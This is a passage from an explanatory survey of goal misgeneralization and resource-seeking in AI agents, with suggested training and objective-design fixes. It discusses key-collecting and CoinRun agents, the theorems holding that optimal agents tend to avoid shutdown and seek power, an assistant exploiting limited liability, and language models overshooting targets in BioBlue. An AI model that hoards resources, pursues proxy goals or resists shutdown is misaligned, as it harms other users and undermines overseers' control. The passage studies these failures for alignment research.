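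An agent can meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. What it learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. In another of the researchers' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the reward gave it no reason to prefer the colour or the shape. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

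An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location to some extent until the region was quite large.

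The researchers admit that their conditions rule out few tasks, since almost every real task needs varied training and has features that correlate with success. So a designer can't tell from the reward alone which goal an agent will learn.

### Habits or goals

The key collector may have no goal, just a habit of moving towards anything on the screen that looks like a key. Its pursuit of the keys in its inventory fits this reading well, because an agent that aimed to possess keys would have no reason to chase ones it already had. But the habit can't be a memorized series of movements, since the agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen.

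Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not anything inside the model represents the goal. This definition is enough to recognize the failure, but not to predict what the agent will do when its usual way of getting keys stops working.

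Langosco and colleagues tried a formal test of whether a recorded path came from an agent heading for some square of a grid or from a "device", a fixed table of reactions to whatever lies directly ahead. The test classifies the source as an agent if an agent would be much more likely than a device to produce the path. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the paths that headed reliably for the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

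The researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on how limited the device is. The device in this test had no information about its own position, whereas a table listing the right move for every square would produce the same paths as an agent heading for one fixed square.

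More direct evidence comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest.

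So no single goal explains both components, which is some evidence for habit. It isn't decisive, because the critic guides training but doesn't choose moves afterwards, and the actor could have had a goal of its own, such as getting as far right as possible.

Researchers could get better evidence by changing the value of keys or how the agent can get them. They could briefly retrain the agent in one kind of maze where picking up a key reduces its reward, then return it to the original mazes. If a goal of owning keys drove its behaviour, and the retraining removed that goal, the agent should immediately stop collecting keys in every maze. If the behaviour was a habit, it should weaken mainly in situations similar to the retraining. Researchers could also teach the agent to use a lever for some other purpose, then connect the lever to a supply of keys. If the agent used the lever to get keys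 without having practised this, habit alone would not explain its behaviour.

Whether the agent has acquiring the resource as a goal affects how much harm it could do, since an agent with that goal might find new ways to get the resource, including taking it from others. The distinction matters less for training, because either kind of agent needs experience of situations where collecting more has no benefit.

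### Evidence from language-model agents

Most of these experiments used small networks trained from scratch on one game, whereas a language model has already learned from its earlier training what keys are for. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the wider importance of the experiments for this reason. It argues that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, and that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems.

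That objection is a fair reason not to treat the key collector as a model of every future agent. But it relies on what models write when asked, and a model that can explain a mistake may still make it during a long task. Gopher's prompt instructed it to give the answer once it had all the values, but it still asked for the value of 6. This shows that a correct instruction may not override a learned pattern, though Gopher is an old model, so the example doesn't show how often newer ones fail.

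*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks at behaviour instead. In one of its grid worlds, a language-model agent had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and it always succeeded. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. They found that such useless objects systematically influenced the agent's behaviour.

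This resembles the key collector's behavior, but the cause may differ. The agent received its task in a prompt, so it could have pursued the key because keys usually matter in games and stories. To show the same effect, researchers would have to train a language-model agent on tasks where some resource is scarce, reward only the finished task, and then test the agent where the resource is plentiful. They would also need to compare the trained agent with the same model before that training.

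With language models, the reward may also be wrong from the start, because developers often learn it from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that common methods of learning a reward this way give high reward to situations that people choose only because they expect something good to follow. For example, if Alice eats vegetables for her health, an assistant may conclude that she enjoys them. The paper constructs an environment in which this confusion leads to very bad outcomes. Developers should therefore rule out this fault in the reward before broadening the training.

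### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent missed it far less often in levels where it could be anywhere. More randomization reduced the misses further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The agent therefore only needed to see enough positions to make "run to the end" an unreliable way of getting the coin.

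The figure of 2% doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid games and varied the share of "revealing" training levels, in which the intended and unintended goals called for different behaviour. In their version of keys and chests, most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training on a random mixture needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in this game and in a game with cheese in a corner, but about 1% in a game with cheese on a dish.

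Longer training can make up for some missing variety. In the dish game, when 0.1% of the training levels were revealing, agents gradually stopped making the mistake as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't achieve what most of the methods described below achieved in 200 million.

The paper's first theorem gives the reason. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the key collector loses 0.5 in mazes with spare keys and nothing in other mazes. If mazes with spare keys make up 1% of training and 90% of the agent's later work, it loses an average of 0.005 in training and 0.45 afterwards. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because inductive biases may still favour the intended goal.

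### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most room to improve. Regret measures this:

regret = best possible return in a level − the agent's return in that level

Without discounting, the best policy in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests opens all three chests. An agent that runs out of time after opening one has a regret of 2. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best policy can open only three chests, so an agent that opens three has zero regret. Regret is also zero if walls block off every chest, because no policy could do better.

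Levels should not be chosen simply by low return, because impossible levels also give low return. When the researchers tried this in the corner game, in most runs about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the usual levels. The agents didn't become competent even at ordinary levels.

The most flexible selection method in the study, called ACCEL, works as follows:

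1. Generate a batch of levels from the usual training mixture and run the current agent in them without training on the results.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level and keep the levels with the highest estimates, up to a total of 4,096.
3. In other rounds, draw levels from this store, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update the estimates.
4. Make 12 small random changes to each level just used for training, such as moving a wall or a key. Estimate the agent's regret in the changed versions and store those with high regret.
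5. Repeat. As the agent improves at a level, its regret there falls and other levels take its place.

In theory, this solves the problem. If training brings the agent's largest regret in any level down to 0.01, the agent can't lose more than 0.01 on average in any mixture of those levels. But this guarantee assumes that the method always finds the worst levels, that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level it is in, and that the reward is correct there too. It also doesn't cover situations outside the set of levels the designers provided.

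The results for keys and chests depended on how the researchers estimated regret. Their games are small enough that they could calculate the best possible return exactly, which for keys and chests meant checking 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect keys and open chests. With exact values, ACCEL produced agents that behaved as intended at every positive share of revealing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

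Most designers can't calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the same level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than ordinary random training. If the agent has only ever opened one chest in a maze where it could open three, its best past result equals its present one, so its estimated regret is zero. The agent then appears to have mastered the maze, and training moves on to others. The estimate worked better in the two cheese games.

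Selection also takes longer. A run of keys and chests took about 110 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 60. So if designers already know that spare keys are the problem, putting them in 10% of the mazes is simpler. Regret is more useful when they don't know which feature of training is misleading the agent, provided they have a good way to estimate the best return.

Neither approach can select levels that don't exist. In the main experiments, ACCEL's small changes never altered the number of keys or chests, so it couldn't create a maze with spare keys if the training mixture had none. When the researchers let it change those numbers, it filled its store with such mazes even from a mixture without any. The designer's choice of what can vary therefore matters more than the selection method.

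### Training cases for each resource

The most direct way to apply these findings is to train the agent on some cases where each resource is scarce, some where it is ample and some where it is useless. A resource is ample if the task needs it but the agent could easily collect too much, and useless if it does nothing for the task. The table gives examples for a maze, the hospital robot and a language-model agent that can search the web.

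| Resource | Scarce | Ample | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Keys but no chests, and a reward for reaching the exit |
| Battery charge | Too little for the trip | Enough for the trip, with room for more | Battery already full |
| Web searches | Several needed, few allowed | One needed, many allowed | The answer is in a file the agent already has |

1. List everything that the agent can collect or use up, and anything else that usually goes along with success in training. Include requests for information, since Gopher's needless questions followed the same pattern as spare keys.
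2. Build all three cases for each resource, and vary their surroundings. If spare keys appear only in large mazes, the agent may learn to stop collecting in large mazes.
3. Check that the agent can tell the cases apart. If the robot can't read its battery level, it can't learn to skip a top-up when the battery is full.
4. Calculate the return of "collect everything" and "collect what the task needs" in each case. Multiply the difference by the share of training runs that the case makes up. For the robot, a full battery in 2% of runs gives a difference of 0.0064, and in a third of runs about 0.11, or more than 1% of the return.
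5. If the difference is still tiny, look for a real cost that the reward leaves out, such as a deadline after which the medicine is no use.
6. Start with at least 10% of runs for each case and record the agent's score for each case separately. An overall average can look good while the agent fails in every run with spare resources.

Keeping training cases where the resource is scarce is as important as adding cases where it is plentiful. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents only on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agents did poorly in mazes where keys were scarce.

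The list in step 1 is the hardest part, because designers easily overlook features that never change in training. A language model may help. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of an agent that had trained with cheese near one corner of a maze. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location, and suggested moving the cheese around.

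The researchers assumed that they couldn't obtain the true reward in the new mazes, so they had the language model compare pairs of the agent's attempts there. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used that for the rest of the agent's training. Compared with training on the original reward throughout, this improved results for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear and made no difference for three. It didn't help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place. The method replaces a correct reward with an estimate, which can introduce a new fault. A designer who can get the true reward in the new cases should therefore use it and take only the suggestions from the language model.

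Shah and colleagues suggest handling differences that nobody anticipates by keeping several models that all fit the training and asking a person when the models disagree. But the models may share the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across training runs with different random starting points, so a group of key collectors that differed only in their starting points would probably all pick up every key. To give a useful warning, the models would also have to differ in other ways, such as their network design or the mazes they trained on.

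## Working out when a task makes extra resources worth taking

An agent can learn to leave spare keys alone because they don't help with its task. But an extra unit of a resource often helps at least slightly, and in those cases varied training alone won't teach the agent to leave it. The designer has to work out how much is worth taking and whether the agent's reward is highest when it takes that amount.

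### A job that extra computing makes safer

Suppose an agent runs a job that pays 10 if it succeeds. With no extra computing the job fails with probability 0.2, and each extra unit of computing halves that probability. With n extra units the expected pay is

10 × (1 − 0.2/2ⁿ) = 10 − 2/2ⁿ

so the nth unit adds 2/2ⁿ. The last two columns of the table subtract a different cost per unit from the expected pay.

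| Extra units | Chance of success | Value of the last unit | Pay, if each unit costs the owner 0.05 | Pay, if each unit costs other users 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 8.95 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.5 | 9.40 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.25 | 9.60 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.125 | 9.68 | 7.88 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.063 | 9.69 | 7.44 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 0.031 | 9.67 | 6.97 |

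If units are free, the best policy never stops taking more, because every unit adds something, though the tenth adds only 0.002. If each unit costs 0.05, the agent stops at five. If units are free but other users lose 0.5 for each one taken, taking more than two is unjustifiable. The second unit only breaks even, so one is as good as two, and one is better if the owner also pays 0.05 per unit.

An agent that pays 0.05 and is indifferent to other users still takes five units of extra computing. Compared with taking none, this leaves its owner 1.69 better off and the other users 2.5 worse off, so the total, counting both costs, falls from 8 to 7.19.

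The agent took extra computing because its reward left out a cost. It understood its job, and nobody rewarded it for taking computing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such gaps to those in contracts, whose drafters also struggle to turn what they want into terms that guide behaviour. The paper counts an AI system as misaligned whenever the system acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that definition, the agent with five units is misaligned, even though it does its job almost perfectly.

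How far a low price distorts the outcome depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra unit shrinks. If each unit halves the risk of failure, cutting the price from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the agent's demand only from 5 units to 11. If n extra units instead leave a failure probability of 0.2/(n + 1), the first unit is still worth 1 and the agent still takes 5 units at 0.05, but it takes 62 at 0.0005. A designer can't tell these cases apart very well by measuring the success rate with only one or two extra units, so it is worth measuring at ten or twenty too.

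Rewarding the agent for the resource itself would be a different fault, the one that caused the hospital robot's endless top-ups. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that even a small reward of this kind can lead an agent to pursue it instead of the goal. In its example, reaching the goal gives a large reward M but then leaves the agent in an ordinary situation for a very long time. An agent that stays at a stepping stone with a reward of M/20 therefore gets more reward on average than one that goes on to the goal.

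### The claim that most goals favour gathering

In the computing example, the designer knows the agent's reward. An argument in AI safety, made by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, tries to reach a similar conclusion about agents whose goals nobody knows. Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

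Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists resources among the standard candidates for things that are useful for many different goals, along with information, staying in operation, keeping options open, improving one's own reasoning and protecting one's goals from change. He suggests that many or all of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to get what one wants.

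David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Usefulness:** having the thing would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to go after it.
- **Degree:** they are likely to go after so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The fact that a resource would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, because the agent can have other goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even if an agent does pursue resources, that doesn't show how much it will seek. Most people seek some money, but very few seek control of the world.

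Hoarding is much milder than the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind, but the same distinctions apply. In the computing example, every additional unit is useful, however many the agent already has. Whether it pursues a sixth unit depends on the price, and an agent whose reward included other users' losses would stop at one or two. Thorstad's scruples about the bank restrain him in the same way that counting those losses would restrain the agent. His objection is therefore convincing for an agent that cares about several things, but much less convincing for one whose training rewarded a single number.

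### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace the informal argument with mathematics. They define the power of a situation as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best return from s − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting situation, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

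Suppose each situation has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one situation permanently, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single draw. If an agent can move freely between two places and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such places, its power is n/(n + 1). The tenth place adds less than 0.01, so extra places have diminishing returns here, just as computing units do.

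The theorems apply to any reward function and don't assume that rewards are random. The method is to assign the function's values to the situations in every possible way and count how many assignments favour each option. Suppose an agent must choose between being off and entering a room with two places where it can stay, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four an agent that cares about the long run does better to enter the room. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that most of these assignments do.

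Turner and colleagues prove three main results of this kind:

- If the options in one situation include a relabelled copy of all the options in another, the one with more options has more power for at least as many assignments as the reverse.
- If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and one region contains a copy of the other's options, then going to the larger region is optimal at least as often. This holds for any discount factor.
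- If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policies tend to end up in larger sets of places to stay. They therefore tend to avoid any single state that they could never leave.

Turner and colleagues apply the last of these to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen and staying alive keeps thousands of others reachable. Most assignments of reward favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. A follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the minimum share of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown in a small test environment from half to three-quarters. It also suggests that as few as one in a million might favour Pac-Man dying at once.

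The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent always knows which one it is in, that its reward depends only on that situation, and that it acts optimally. Turner and colleagues accept that agents cannot observe everything in most real tasks and that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. The count also weights every assignment of rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with some care.

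None of the theorems is about accumulating resources; Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to do so to the detriment of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The tendency to seek power can also make an agent more careful. A robot crossing a room with a vase usually does better not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would remove options.

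One of their lesser results applies directly to hoarding. If an agent can move between two situations in a single step each way, with certainty, then the power of the two situations differs by at most the range of rewards times 1 − γ. Suppose the agent holds a machine in one situation and has returned it in the other, rewards run from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.99. Holding the machine then gives at most 0.01 more power. On this model, an agent has little general reason to keep a resource that is always available on request. Like people, it has a stronger incentive to stockpile when supply is slow or uncertain.

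### Which steps the critics dispute

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the usefulness claim as it applies to power. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that, without more specific assumptions about what an agent wants, nobody can show it will seek power in any troubling sense.

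According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work finds some tendency to keep options open. But disempowering people may close options, for example by leaving fewer others to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes keeping an option from making it as certain as possible. This distinction matters a good deal for hoarding, because the sixth unit of computing opens no new option and only makes finishing the job slightly more certain. The reason to expect an agent to take that unit therefore comes from the arithmetic of the task, with little support from theorems that count options.

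Thorstad's objections to the theorems target three different steps in the argument. One is the step from claiming that agents will pursue something to claiming how far they will go to get it. The theorems show a tendency to avoid being switched off, but he regards this as relevant mainly once an agent already has harmful aims, because it explains why people couldn't easily stop it. It doesn't show that agents will have such aims, since an agent might keep its options open in order to save whales.

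Another objection is that the usefulness result depends on which states the modeller includes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of the network outside it, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, and counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

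This seems right as a criticism of the counting. Splitting "parked in the pharmacy" into a thousand slightly different parked states would change what the theorem implies about the hospital robot, even though a delivery would be worth the same.

The remaining objection is that what holds for most reward functions may not hold for an actual agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber. Similarly, an agent's designers and training make some rewards far more likely than others, and the theorems don't account for these influences.

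That objection is strong for an agent with a known task, but weaker when nobody knows which goal the agent has learned, as with the key collector, because then we have to survey possible goals somehow. But the survey should give more weight to the goals that training tends to produce, and counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally doesn't do that.

Some researchers have tried to account for the difference between perfect agents and trained ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes Turner and colleagues' paper as a chapter and extends the theory to learned policies in the next. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue in 2023 that power-seeking can be, as their title puts it, "probable and predictive for trained agents". Their reply addresses the assumption of perfect behaviour, but it builds on the same model as the original theorems and so may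 share some of their other problems. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to apply to such extensions.

Tarsney addresses the usefulness claim itself in reply to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He drops the assumption that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. They maximize expected utility, but they can rank the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any ranking.

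He concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but he also proves that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. If the hospital robot could fill its battery without giving anything up, a full battery would be at least as good as a half-full one for any goal that doesn't involve the battery itself. But topping up takes four steps, and a robot that has topped up can no longer arrive at step 20. Each choice makes something possible that the other rules out, so which is better depends on the task. Almost every real act of gathering resources also rules something out.

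Tarsney thinks the general argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the same reasoning, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have given up nothing to get there. For the ordinary agents most designers build, the general argument is a reason to check whether the agent takes too many resources, and that check has to use the actual task, prices and supply.

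### Goods that the objective leaves out

In the computing example, the objective left out a single cost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case, in which people care about several goods but the agent's objective includes only some of them. More of any good is better, but all the goods draw on a shared resource, so producing more of one eventually means having less of another.

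Their main example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more expensive to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

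| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the agent's objective counts | What people care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the short list helps at first, and halfway through, people are better off by 4. After that, the agent's score keeps rising, but people lose everything they had gained and end up worse off than when they started. A designer who tested the system only in its early stages would see both the agent's score and people's welfare rise.

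Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles, every unlisted good ends at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the agent could trade a little of it for revenue and raise its score, so the optimization would not have settled. This happens even if the agent has no dislike of diversity. In the computing example, the agent takes all 20 units if they are free to it. The last ten add less than 0.002 to its expected pay, while the other users lose 5.

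In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because nothing can go below zero. A further theorem shows that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns are typically enough to ensure. The second is that at least one unlisted good can fall low enough to do real harm. When both conditions hold, the loss is unlimited for any incomplete list and any method of optimization.

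The theorem describes where optimization ends up, not how long that takes, so an agent that stops early may do only good. It also assumes that more of a listed good always improves the objective, which excludes tasks with a definite end point. A robot with one delivery to make, for example, has no use for extra resources once the medicine has arrived, although it can still seek them if it wants to be ever more certain of the delivery.

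Two changes to the model remove the guaranteed loss. The first is to have the agent pursue its list while holding every unlisted good steady, so that any gain on the list is a real gain, but designers would have to protect goods they may not have thought of. The second is to let people revise the list as the work proceeds. At the start of the example, moving a little attention to revenue adds about seven times as much value as the lost diversity takes away. At 5 each, the gain and loss are equal, and beyond that point diversity should replace revenue on the list.

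Revising the list is guaranteed to help only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and never gives up an unlisted good without gaining a listed one in return. If it might destroy diversity for almost no revenue, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. With both changes, the process leads to the best possible state, provided people can tell at each revision which goods currently matter most and least.

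### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

A fixed budget meant to limit how much an agent takes also changes which policy is best if the run ends when the budget runs out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between gambles and must stop when its budget reaches zero. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to study when such an agent stops acting as its owner would like.

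Rewards increase the agent's budget and losses reduce it. If the agent has 10 left and incurs a loss of 100, its budget drops to zero and the run ends. The agent loses only 10, and its owner may have to bear the other 90. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

In their example an assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when it reaches zero.

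| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | True average | Average for an agent with 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask vaguely for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But with one reply left and a budget of 10, the agent does best by giving the very detailed answer, because it will never bear most of the possible loss of 100.

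When many replies remain, the danger of being cut off matters more, and the same low budget makes the agent cautious. It asks vague questions to build up satisfaction before it risks a useful answer. Starting from 10, it needs eleven of these questions to reach 21, the first level at which one dissatisfied reaction can't end the conversation, and the user gets no answers in the meantime. The agent has a good reason to hoard satisfaction, even though nobody rewarded it for the stock itself. With a large enough budget, it stops hoarding and picks the reply with the best true average.

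So a low budget can produce opposite faults, depending on how far ahead the agent plans. In the assistant example, the agent stopped choosing the risky reply at a planning horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. Low budgets also complicate the idea that agents generally avoid states they can't leave. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a game with a silver coin that always pays 1 and a gold coin that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. A player with a budget of 1 and three rounds left can expect to finish with 6.88 by starting with gold and 6.50 by starting with silver, even though starting with gold has an even chance of ending the game immediately.

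They tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on this game. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to think as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better opening, and all five models chose it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also told the models to maximize expected returns, so the models that chose gold were following instructions. Still, the results suggest that a model able to reason carefully can find and use limited liability without anyone pointing it out.

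A bigger penalty for the bad outcome doesn't work, because the assistant can't lose more than it has. If it has 10 left, it loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. The designer has to make a safer action more attractive instead, which is certain to work only if that action leads to outcomes that the risky one never produces. A larger reward for satisfying users won't separate the moderate answer from the very detailed one, since both can satisfy the user. Rewarding the neutral reaction works, but only by steering the agent towards vague questions.

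The model has one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent whose budget is also its reward. A quota of machine hours or web searches fits the model less closely, because using a search doesn't lower the agent's reward. But if the run ends when the agent uses its last search, the agent still has a reason to save it, even when searching now would help the user. The designer can remove that particular reason by blocking further searches but letting the agent finish with what it has. If the run has to end when the quota runs out, the designer should calculate the best policy at low budgets, both with few steps left and with many, and count the losses other people bear after the agent has stopped.

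## Limiting how much an agent seeks and how much it can take

The agent in the computing example takes every free unit because each one makes success slightly more likely. A designer can rewrite the objective so that the agent no longer gains from taking more, or restrict what it can reach. Restrictions leave the incentive in place, but they still work when the objective is wrong.

The example stays the same throughout. The job is worth 10 and succeeds 80% of the time without extra computing. Each extra unit of computing halves the risk of failure, 20 units are available, and other users lose 0.5 for each unit the agent takes.

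### Targets that the agent can meet

Suppose the owner decides that a 95% chance of success is good enough. The agent now gets 10 for any plan that reaches 95% and nothing otherwise. Two units are enough to reach the target, but 20 units earn the same 10, so the agent has no reason to stop at two. It needs a penalty for each unit it takes, and even 0.001 per unit would be enough.

Doubt about whether the plan meets the target gives the agent a reason to take more. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the job is harder than expected and fails 40% of the time without help. If the job is that hard, the agent needs three units to reach 95%. The third unit raises the chance of meeting the target from 90% to 100%, which is worth 1. Under the original objective, with the same doubt, the third unit would be worth only about 0.28. The target gives an uncertain agent more reason to take the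 extra unit because the whole reward depends on meeting it. If the agent also thinks there is a 1% chance that the job fails 80% of the time without help, a fourth unit is worth another 0.1.

One fix is to count the target as met once the agent is 90% sure it has met it. Two units are then enough again, and the small penalty per unit stops the agent from taking more. The agent must be able to reach the required confidence, or it will keep taking units to become more certain.

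The designer can also set a target for the stock itself and penalise the agent for holding more or less than that. For example, if the target is two units, the reward for holding n units could be −(n − 2)². Researchers call this homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. It needs no separate penalty for each unit, but the right stock varies between jobs. This agent would still collect two units for an easy job that doesn't need any and would succeed 95% of the time without them.

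Small agents can learn to approach such targets. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent had set points of 1 and 2 for two resources and was approaching both by 8,000 training iterations. It started well below both, so it had to learn to gather resources, which is easier to show than restraint.

When an agent has several targets, they can conflict. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) uses a grid with a separate map for each resource and an agent whose internal stocks run down over time. If the agent stays where one resource is plentiful, that stock reaches its set point while the others run down. As the title indicates, the paper favours giving the agent separate modules for its competing needs.

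### BioBlue: bounded targets over long runs

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold quantities at stated targets without special training. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the current amounts and its latest rewards and replied with how much to take, in whole numbers.

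| Simulation | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable stock | Harvest steadily from a stock that regrows faster when more is left | GPT-4o-mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One bounded target | Hold one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two bounded targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models pushed one quantity far beyond its target |
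| Two growing totals | Split up to 10 units per step, when more of the same kind is worth less and less | Both models put everything into one total |

The failures usually came after a good start. In one run with two bounded targets, GPT-4o-mini handled both quantities well for about 40 steps. It then kept consuming the second resource when it already had too much, and finished at 327 against a target of 100. In another run, it increased its consumption by five at almost every step. By the end it was taking 325 units at a time, and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target.

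In the simulation with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the existing total, adding a unit to the second total was worth about seven times as much as adding one to the first at the end. A hint in the prompt that balance is beneficial improved the results but did not prevent such failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o-mini put everything into one total from step 6 to the end.

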